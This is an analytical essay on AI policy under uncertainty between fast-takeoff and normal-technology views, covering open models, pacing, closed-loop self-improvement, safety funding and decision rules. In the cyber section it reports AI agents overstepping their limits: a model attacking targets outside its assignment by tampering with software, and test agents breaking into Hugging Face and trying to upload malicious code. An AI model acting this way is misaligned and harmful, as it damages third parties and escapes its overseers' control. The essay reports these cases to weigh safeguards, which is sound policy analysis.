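Any one country would have struggled to ban dangerous open models in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability in late September with a score of 58. The best open-weight model was MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which reported a score of 46.3 for it, and the next two open-weight models were also Chinese. An American ban would have stopped American companies such as Meta, which released an open-weight model in August, from competing with these models, but it would have left all three on the internet.

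Open models lag behind closed ones, and this gap is useful to both camps. It supports the AI Futures Project's expectation that companies will reach dangerous abilities first, and it gives defenders some warning, since they can see what closed models do before an open one catches up. A regulator could use that time to decide whether a release adds much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. Publishing a model changes little if criminals already have an equivalent tool, but it could change a great deal if no such tool exists.

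Narayanan and Kapoor advise promoting open releases while staying ready to change course, but changing course affects only models that haven't been released yet. A government that decides in 2028 that open release was a mistake can't undo the releases of 2027. So even someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely has reason to be stricter about openly releasing a model with new abilities than one that resembles models already in use.

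Openness also affects how much people learn about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that independent researchers can study open models more thoroughly, while a company that keeps its model private can monitor how customers use it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and private models. A common standard could still hurt open developers if it required them to monitor users continuously, which is impossible once people run a model on their own machines.

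### Who gets the strongest hacking tools

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities of their most advanced models, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave the full capabilities only to a small group of testers, though it said it planned to widen access. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with those refusals switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

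Those results are a strong reason to restrict access, but the restriction also keeps the tools from some people who need them for defence. A large software company can negotiate early access, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or a town council with one technician probably can't. Suppose selected companies get the tools six months before everyone else. They may find a flaw in a web browser and fix it on most computers within weeks. But a hospital that needs nine months to update a scanner will still be exposed for three months after attackers get the same tools.

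In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting such capabilities would be counterproductive unless the balance shifted towards attackers. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call it plausible that better agents will upset that balance, and they want urgent action to help defenders. They admit that they misjudged how quickly AI would improve in fields such as cybersecurity, partly because its abilities are uneven.

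Restricting customers' access does not prevent harm that begins inside the developer. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their original essay paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. The AI Futures Project had argued that regulation should start with the leading companies, and the year's events have supported that argument.

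A limited head start for defenders is easier to justify than a permanent restriction. Companies could publish the criteria for early access, reserve places for hospitals and maintainers of open-source software, and say when they will review the limits. Otherwise a few companies will decide privately who counts as a defender, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that kind of concentrated power.

Resilience and nonproliferation also affect each other over time. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the normal-technology view of jobs but thinks that AI's unexpected dangers may justify government limits on what companies can release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay defending the normal-technology view against him, replies that neglecting resilience makes such limits seem necessary. Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier than repairing the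 computer systems of thousands of hospitals and councils, so politicians may put off the repairs until a restriction is the only quick option left. Someone who distrusts nonproliferation therefore has a strong reason to fund resilience early.

### Slowing development

Proposals to slow AI became much more prominent in the second half of 2026. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that safety work was falling behind and that the industry should slow down. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly endorsed the idea, but later that month InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026)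 noted that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation.

The companies have also paused some work on their own initiative. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. At the end of November, Amodei asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI.

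On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards are meant to keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

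The more closely a rule measures actual danger, the less it will interfere with a normal world. A limit on superintelligence would do no harm if superintelligence never arrived, but a limit on perplexity might hold back ordinary products considerably, because they also improve when models predict text better. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do once a company gives them tools and lets them run for days.

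Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would have done, a loss large enough to need its own estimate. It could reduce competition too. Competition authorities usually distrust agreements between companies to move at a common pace, even for safety's sake, and Business Today has carried accusations that the leading companies are holding back progress to control the market. Open criteria and outside evaluators would make it harder for companies to use safety as a cover for market control.

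Narayanan and Kapoor support some forms of pacing. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves to be a main way to stop firms from developing frontier AI faster than their own controls allow. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has similarly proposed developing AI only as fast as confidence in its safety permits. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki favours combining continued development and stronger oversight with a coordinated slowdown when necessary. Under either approach, a company with good controls could keep developing AI. The remaining disagreement is over how much confidence is enough, and whether control without reliable alignment could ever provide it. Kapoor and Narayanan think a company does more good by spending its next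 dollar on control.

International competition is harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project notes that Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, and it believes that armed forces depend on the same companies that would have to slow down. A government that sees a lead in AI as a military advantage will hesitate to give it up, even if it thinks a slower pace would be safer for everyone.

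### Would a few extra years matter?

The economics writer Noah Smith objected to pacing in November 2026, arguing that if AI improves itself explosively once it passes some threshold, slowing progress only postpones the explosion. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith does not believe governments could arrange one, because any country or company that kept going would gain too large an advantage. He also thinks alignment researchers would fall behind as soon as the explosion began, and the AI itself would then decide what its successors valued.

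His dates follow from simple arithmetic. If AI would reach the threshold in *T* years at the present pace, and a policy reduces the pace to a fraction *s*, then:

*years gained = T/s − T*

Halving the pace of AI progress delays the threshold by as much time as was left when the policy began. A government that starts when the threshold is two years away gains two years, but only six months if it waits until the threshold is six months away. If Smith is right that pacing gains little time, anyone who wants that time should start early. This assumes that everyone slows down. If only the leading company does, and its nearest rival is a year behind, the delay lasts no more than about a year.

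A two-year delay could matter. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so companies could make real progress in that time just by adopting them. Laws need time too. If an explosion came in 2028, the year Illinois's audits begin, the auditors might not have finished their first reports. By 2030, they would have completed two rounds, and legislators would have had a chance to fix the rules. Software makers and hospitals could also use the time to repair known weaknesses.

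Smith's point about alignment is stronger, since nobody expects human researchers to keep up with an intelligence explosion. But they could do a lot before it starts. If a misaligned system would pass its aims on to its successors, as the AI Futures Project fears, then the aims of the system that starts the explosion matter a great deal, and researchers would spend the extra years trying to get them right. They may still fail, particularly if they can't find the important problems until they have more capable models to study.

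Even a modest improvement in the odds would be valuable. In the earlier made-up example, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone was 1%. If a two-year delay removed a twentieth of that risk, it would be worth $5,000 to each American at the value regulators place on a life, or about $1.7 trillion in total. The delay could cost more than that, so pacing may not be worthwhile, but the fact that it gains "only a few years" is not a sufficient reason to dismiss it.

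Smith concedes that pacing might help researchers keep up if progress stays steady. Steady progress may be the more likely case. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects very rapid progress and warns that he could be wrong. If he is right, there may be no explosion to postpone, and a slower pace would mainly give institutions more time to respond to each new capability.

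### Regulating closed-loop self-improvement

The dispute narrows when it turns from the general pace of AI to who is directing the research. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research Claude was carrying out, and many readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan disagreed in a Substack note late that month, arguing that delegating tasks to AI is far from automating the whole research process, and that automating the process is not the same as speeding up progress. People can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but they still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people regular chances to notice problems and intervene.

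Full recursive self-improvement could remove those chances. A system that chose its own research goals, ran the experiments and trained its successor would be a closed loop in which no person had to understand and approve the next step. Narayanan thinks regulating such a loop is more important and more tractable than regulating the amount of computing power used in training. He makes this exception even though most of his framework explains why AI needs no drastic restrictions.

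He was responding in part to OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September. OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". It wanted the decision to depend on whether people could keep control and on informed democratic choices. It warned that people could otherwise be unable to supervise research they no longer understood.

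People who disagree about much else support some limit. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, written out of concern about runaway systems, proposes a moratorium on AI that improves itself or trains other AI without a human in the loop, and guesses that this might make the world 20% safer. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee's essay giving a personal view, argues against broad restrictions on using AI to improve AI, which researchers have done for years. But it supports laws everywhere that would keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop their systems.

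A narrow rule like this fits both worlds better than a general slowdown does. If Narayanan is right, companies will need people to direct their research anyway, so requiring them to keep people in charge will barely slow them. If he is wrong and AI can do the whole job faster alone, the rule will slow research much more, but only when people most need the rule. It also partly addresses Smith's objection, because governments could forbid the closed loop without halting all AI progress. But his point about rivals still applies. The more a company could gain by closing the loop, the more tempted it would be to break the rule.

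Lawmakers would first have to define recursive self-improvement. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* notes that some companies use the term for any help AI gives in building models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. A rule based on the broad meaning would ban ordinary programming tools, but one based on the narrow meaning might be too easy to satisfy. A company could claim to have a human in the loop if one employee approved hundreds of experiments a day without understanding them. The law would need to require that people set the research goals, understand the important changes before training begins, and have the power and time to refuse. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether OpenAI's plans meet that standard. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can set its own research questions and run experiments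 with less human supervision.

Regulators would also find a closed loop harder to measure than computing power, which they can estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR called the estimate very uncertain, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from the public report. A company may have good reasons to keep its research methods secret, but a regulator could not enforce a limit on self-improvement without seeing the evidence Anthropic redacted.

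OpenAI has proposed shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, and oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. According to InfoCom, OpenAI does not intend the standards to work as a licensing system or to require approval before release, and each government would decide whether to make them law. This avoids much of what Narayanan and Kapoor dislike about licensing, but if a review found a company close to handing its research over to AI, the standards alone would give nobody the authority to stop it.

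## What does it cost to prepare for the less likely world?

A foundation that spends $10 million on alignment research gives up whatever else it could have done with the money. Economists call the value of the best use forgone the opportunity cost, and it can be larger or smaller than the price. Suppose the foundation's best alternative was a programme against AI-assisted fraud that would have been worth $15 million to the people it protected. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the alignment research may still be worth $4 million, perhaps because it makes chatbots more reliable. The foundation has then lost $11 million by preparing for the wrong world:

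*loss = value of the best alternative − value the preparation still has*

The same formula applies to researchers' time, political attention and the benefits that a restriction delays, though these are harder to put in dollars. It also applies whichever world you consider less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is the fast world, while *AI 2027* suggests it is the normal one.

### Where the money goes now

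Philanthropic spending on catastrophic risk from AI has grown very quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

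Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, who together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some figures are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure. It said in June that it was finalising AI grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November.

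Governments spend less. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned to spend £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The equivalent American agency gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

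Humanity AI is the closest philanthropic counterpart for present harms. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten foundations would spend the $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. That averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the safety funders expect to give in 2026. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026) reports that the first round of grants, in May 2026, totalled just over $18 million. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is almost nine times as large as that round.

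However, foundations aren't the only institutions that fund work on present harms. Banks pay to stop fraud, regulators enforce privacy law, and universities employ people who study discrimination. Those budgets don't appear in a list of AI funders, so the eighteen-to-one ratio describes only philanthropy.

All of these sums are tiny beside the cost of building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Some of that is unrelated to AI, but the total is nearly 400 times what the thirteen safety funders expect to give. Safety spending at this level competes with other charitable and public uses of money, and takes almost nothing away from AI development.

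### Who is neglected?

Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research that matters in a normal-technology world. The AI Futures Project objects that such research already has most of the resources, citing its ten-to-one count of conference papers and its comparison of headcounts.

In its headcounts, the group compared Microsoft's 400 or more responsible-AI staff with about 125 alignment researchers at all companies. To get 125, it took an estimate of 300 alignment researchers worldwide in late 2022, accepted a projection that there would be 500 by 2025, and assumed that a quarter worked at companies. As a check, it noted that OpenAI's former Superalignment team had 25 members. The total would be between 125 and 250 if that team made up 10% to 20% of all alignment researchers at companies, but that share is also a guess.

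The comparison also leaves out most alignment researchers, since three quarters of them work outside companies by the group's own projection. All 500 together would outnumber Microsoft's 400. Fairness researchers also work outside Microsoft, so the group may still be right about which field is larger, but these figures don't show by how much.

A count of conference papers misses alignment research that appears as blog posts or stays inside companies. Elsewhere in the same essay, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't like citing the number of papers as a measure of AI progress, because the number is too easy to game.

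Narayanan and Kapoor give no count. They object to which questions researchers ask, and a thousand papers on bias in hiring software would not show how criminals use AI. Both teams can be right, since fairness may be a much larger field than alignment and some of the most useful questions for a normal world may still have almost no one working on them.

Safety philanthropy has roughly tripled since the AI Futures Project wrote its reply in 2025. One could therefore call catastrophic risk neglected based on the number of papers, or present harms neglected based on foundation grants. Neither ratio shows where the next dollar would do the most good, because that depends on what it would buy.

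### What the same money and people could have done

For Coefficient Giving, the most obvious alternative use of money is global health. The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. At GiveWell's 2021 estimate of $5,000 per life saved, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives. To save as many lives in expectation, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would need a one-in-40,000 chance of saving all eight billion people alive today.

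How demanding that target is depends on the size of the risk. Assume again that a fast world carries a 20% chance of killing everyone. For someone who gives the fast world a 5% chance, the billion dollars must remove 0.25% of the risk to meet the target. For the sceptic who gives it a 0.1% chance, the same money must remove 12.5% of the risk, which would be hard for any research programme to achieve. The opportunity cost is therefore a serious objection for the sceptic, even though the first few million dollars might still be worth spending.

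The $5,000 price may not hold for such large sums. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says the organization made $418 million in grants in 2025 and might exceed $1 billion in 2026. If the cheapest ways to save lives run out as the budget doubles, donors give up less by spending on AI instead.

Safety funding may not come at the expense of work on bias or privacy. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. This suggests that little of the money now going to alignment was previously spent on other AI work.

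People are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint and that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 staff working on AI safety, or more than $13 million in 2026 grants for each. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, or more than $80 million for each.

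One result is that grantmakers spend less time on each proposal. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. This speed makes sense if a takeoff may be a few years away. In a normal world there would have been time to check more carefully, so any bad grants made in the rush are also part of the cost of preparing for a fast takeoff.

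The loss from recruiting a researcher depends on what she would otherwise have done. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, and it hopes that staff at leading AI companies will leave to start safety projects. Normal-world safety loses nothing when an engineer leaves a job making models more capable, though mathematics loses something when a mathematician joins the new institute. The loss falls directly on the normal world when the recruit would otherwise have studied, say, why diagnostic software fails in hospitals.

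Training and experience also keep some of their value if the forecast is wrong. Coefficient thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, and it has a separate team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and the skills they use to test models for hacking ability are useful in either world. Research on supervising systems far beyond human ability is the least transferable work.

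### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics most often object that preparing for the less likely world draws attention away from AI's present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, every warning about extinction leaves less for biased software and fake images.

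In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

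Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all be written the same way. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

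The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which would fall if the headlines distracted people from those harms. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many comparisons the researchers made.

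| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
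| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 points looks unlikely. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

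*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from these results that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions after participants read five headlines in one sitting, while people who follow the news have read such warnings for years. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They could give both a ten, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill this session can't pass two, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. None of the participants was answering as a legislator or a funder, so the study provides little evidence about whether either group neglects present harms after hearing about extinction.

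State legislation gives a little evidence on that point. State legislatures in the United States introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024. The AI Futures Project says that the overwhelming majority concerned bias, privacy, child pornography and similar matters, though some only mentioned AI in passing. It also says that no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law when it wrote in 2025. Years of public warnings about extinction had evidently not stopped legislators from addressing present harms. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, so legislators' priorities may be changing.

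Campaigns about extinction may also achieve too little to justify the attention they use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these messages have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Britain's response in October 2026 fits this pattern, since the government announced its new AI security money two days after organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A campaigner who cares mainly about the fast-takeoff world might therefore do better to talk about harms people can already see, though a law written to address those harms could miss dangerous systems that a company never releases.

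### The cost of delayed benefits

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits a society gives up when it restricts AI. A precise estimate would indeed be unreliable, but a rough calculation still shows which assumptions matter.

Suppose that AI will eventually raise annual American output by 5%, or about $4,250 a person, and that a policy delays this by two years. The benefits may take decades to build up, but the delay still costs two years of benefits at their final level, or $8,500 a person before any discount for time. In the earlier made-up example, a two-year delay that removed a twentieth of a 1% risk of extinction was worth $5,000 to each American. To be worth its cost here, the delay would have to remove about a twelfth of that risk. For the sceptic who puts the risk at 0.02%, removing all of it would be worth only $2,000, so no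 two-year delay could be justified on these numbers.

The calculation assumes that a pause in developing AI delays its benefits by the same length of time. That is probably wrong on the normal-technology view. If reorganising work is the slowest stage, most firms are years behind the models they can already buy. They would lose little from a year without a better model, because they would spend it learning to use the existing ones. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of diffusion, a pause in frontier training would therefore sacrifice less than it first appears to. The same pause would sacrifice more in a fast-takeoff world, since each new model could bring large benefits almost at once if it was safe.

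Restrictions on use, by contrast, act directly on the slow stage. The Knight essay warns against labelling whole fields such as insurance or hiring as high-risk, because the tasks within them range from deciding who gets a job to reading scanned text. It also criticises rules that treat a decision with partial human oversight as having none, because this discourages firms from developing better forms of oversight. Such rules could delay ordinary uses for years without making a takeoff safer.

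Regulation can speed up adoption too. The essay says that an American law of 2000 helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures legally valid, and that federal rules for small drones in 2016 encouraged businesses to use them. A safety rule that establishes who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake might similarly encourage hospitals to adopt AI. Estimates of how much a restriction delays adoption should therefore subtract any increase in adoption that comes from making buyers more confident.

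### False alarms

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic followed, but about 45 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December. It stopped because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

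Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). The mistakes they identified included committing too early to more than was necessary and giving too little thought to the long-term credibility of public institutions. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. A government can likewise build the ability to halt a dangerous training run without using it. If the danger does not appear, that government will have much less to explain than one that halted the industry.

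Even good forecasters will raise many false alarms about unlikely events. If an expert warns of twenty separate disasters that each have a 5% chance, about nineteen won't happen, and the public may stop listening before one does. Attaching a date to a warning makes this worse. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen all give median dates for strong AGI of 2030 or later, but they published a scenario called *AI 2027*. If 2028 begins without a superintelligence, many people will conclude that the forecast failed, and anyone who used the scenario to argue for a law will find it harder to persuade people the next time.

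It can also be hard to tell a false alarm from a prevented disaster. Before 2000, many programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that computers would treat 2000 as 1900. American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the problem had never been serious. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, which supports the second view. But many of them relied less on old computers and could buy software that others had already fixed.

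There may be no such comparison for AI, because a successful safety programme would protect every country at once. The best substitute is evidence from tests with the protection removed. Companies that tested their systems before the year 2000 could see which ones broke when the date changed. The AI Security Institute's trials of GPT-6 Astra with its refusals switched off similarly show what the model does without that safeguard. Developers who keep and publish such results will find it easier to show later that a year without major incidents was not simply luck.

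### Preparing only for a normal world

The opposite mistake is to prepare only for a normal world and then find that AI is automating AI research. The table compares the two mistakes per American, using the same made-up inputs as before. The chance that everyone dies is 20% in a fast world and zero in a normal one. A $1 billion research programme removes 1% of that risk, and a two-year delay removes 5% of it.

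| Measure | Loss from adopting it in a normal world | Loss from omitting it in a fast world |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion research programme | About $3, or more if a better use existed | About $20,000 |
| Two-year delay | $8,500 | $91,500 |

Omitting the research programme when it was needed causes a loss several thousand times as large as funding it when it wasn't. That imbalance remains even if the inputs are badly wrong, unless the programme achieves nothing at all. For the delay, the two losses are within a factor of eleven of each other, and on these numbers a delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a fast world is above 8.5%. Someone can therefore accept the case for research and reject the case for a delay without contradiction.

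Failing to prepare carries similar risks for training and credibility. Training people too late is as wasteful as training them for the wrong problem, and a takeoff lasting months would leave no time to train them. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about organisations, which need time to hire and plan before they can use money well. Reassuring people can damage credibility, just as alarming them can, and the AI Futures Project still cites those who played down Covid-19 in early 2020 as a warning.

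The AI Futures Project also lists problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: slow progress on nuclear power, the American federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and the shortage of housing in big cities. In each case, the effort of acting early looks small compared with the harm the problem does now. The list is biased by hindsight, though, because nobody keeps a record of the precautions that earlier generations were right to skip. The group accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and that planners should therefore discount the benefits of acting early.

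A society that prepared only for a normal world would still have some protection in a fast one, because it would have taken the no-regret measures. It would mainly lack research on supervising systems more capable than people, plans for stopping a dangerous system quickly, and agreements with rival governments. Much of this work is cheap to start. The British budget of October 2026 set aside £40 million, about 60 pence per person, for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that escape control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

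## How should a safety budget be split between the two worlds?

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of three equally priced portfolios. Portfolio F funds work aimed at a fast world, such as research on supervising AI systems more capable than people. Portfolio N funds work aimed at a normal world, such as research on AI-assisted fraud and faulty diagnostic software. Portfolio B funds measures that help in both, such as cyber defence, audits and incident reporting. The table shows how much harm each would avert, in made-up units, after allowing for the chance that the work fails.

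| Portfolio | Harm averted in a fast world | Harm averted in a normal world |
|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 5 |
| N | 5 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 15 |

A foundation that wants to avert the most harm on average needs to assign a probability to the fast world. At 5%, F averts 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75 units on average, N averts 19.25 and B averts 16.75, so the foundation buys N.

A second foundation thinks nobody can give a credible probability, so it chooses the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. F and N would each avert only 5 units in the wrong world, while B would avert at least 15 in either world, so this foundation buys B.

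A third foundation also uses no probabilities, but it wants to limit its regret, so it follows the minimax regret rule. For each world, it works out how far each portfolio would fall short of the best one for that world. It then picks the portfolio whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Portfolio | Regret in a fast world | Regret in a normal world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 15 | 15 |
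| N | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 50 |

The third foundation buys F, though it agrees with the other two about every number in the first table. The second and third foundations would both say they were hedging, but the second buys general-purpose defences while the third spends its whole budget on a world that may be very unlikely. So if a trustee tells the staff to hedge, they still won't know what to buy.

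The foundations still choose differently when they can mix portfolios. If half the money does half the good, the maximin foundation does best with 70% in N and 30% in B, which averts 18.5 units in either world. The minimax-regret foundation does best with 75% in F and 25% in B, which falls 12.5 units short of the best possible result in each world.

### What each rule takes for granted

On these numbers, a foundation that maximizes expected value should buy N if the chance of a fast world is below 10%, B if it is between 10% and about 16.7%, and F if it is higher. It would also value a 5% chance of averting 100 units the same as averting 5 units for certain.

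Maximin can be applied without a probability, but it is based only on the worst case. The second foundation would still buy B if F could avert a million units in a fast world. It would also buy B whether the chance of a fast world were one in a billion or 99%.

Minimax regret accounts for the size of the stakes, but a world with enormous stakes can then determine the choice however unlikely that world is, a problem similar to Pascal's mugger. Adding an option that nobody takes can also change the choice. Suppose a fourth portfolio would avert 60 units in a normal world and none in a fast one. F's largest regret rises to 55, B's stays at 50, and the new portfolio's is 100, so the third foundation switches from F to B.

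*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) describes a rule for funders who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. They find the lowest and highest expected value of each option across the range, then average the two, with more weight on the lowest if they dislike ambiguity. With a range of 1% to 20%, the lowest expected value is 17 units averted for N, about 15 for B and about 6 for F, so a funder who looks only at the lowest figure chooses N. A funder who gives both figures equal weight chooses B by a narrow margin.

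Arguments over decision rules can distract from the more basic question of how well the work would do its job. If F averts only 40 units in a fast world instead of 100, B is better than F in both worlds, and a funder can rule out F without a probability or a theory of regret. But if monitoring and audits fail in a fast world, as the AI Futures Project expects, and B averts only 10 units there instead of 50, B never has the highest expected value, and a funder should switch straight from N to F when the probability of a fast world passes about 13.6%. People who agree on the chance of a fast takeoff could still want different portfolios because they disagree about whether audits would work in one.

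### Caution about impact and caution about the world

The payoff table measures what the foundation achieves, not how much harm remains. Suppose that without the foundation's money AI would do 1,000 units of harm in a fast world and 100 in a normal one. The fast world is then the worst case under every portfolio. F leaves 900 units of harm there, B leaves 950 and N leaves 995. A foundation that applies maximin to the remaining harm therefore chooses F, although it chose B when it applied the same rule to its own results.

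Milder forms of caution have the same problem. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give a good outcome less weight than its probability. In one version, the person squares the probability of doing better than the worst case, so a 40% chance counts as 16%. If a funder applies this rule to the harm it averts, the probability needed to prefer B to N rises from 10% to about 15%, and the probability needed to prefer F to B rises from 16.7% to 41%, because F's large success is unlikely. If the funder applies the rule to the harm that remains, the two thresholds fall to about 5% and 9%, because the fast world is the disaster the funder most wants to make less severe.

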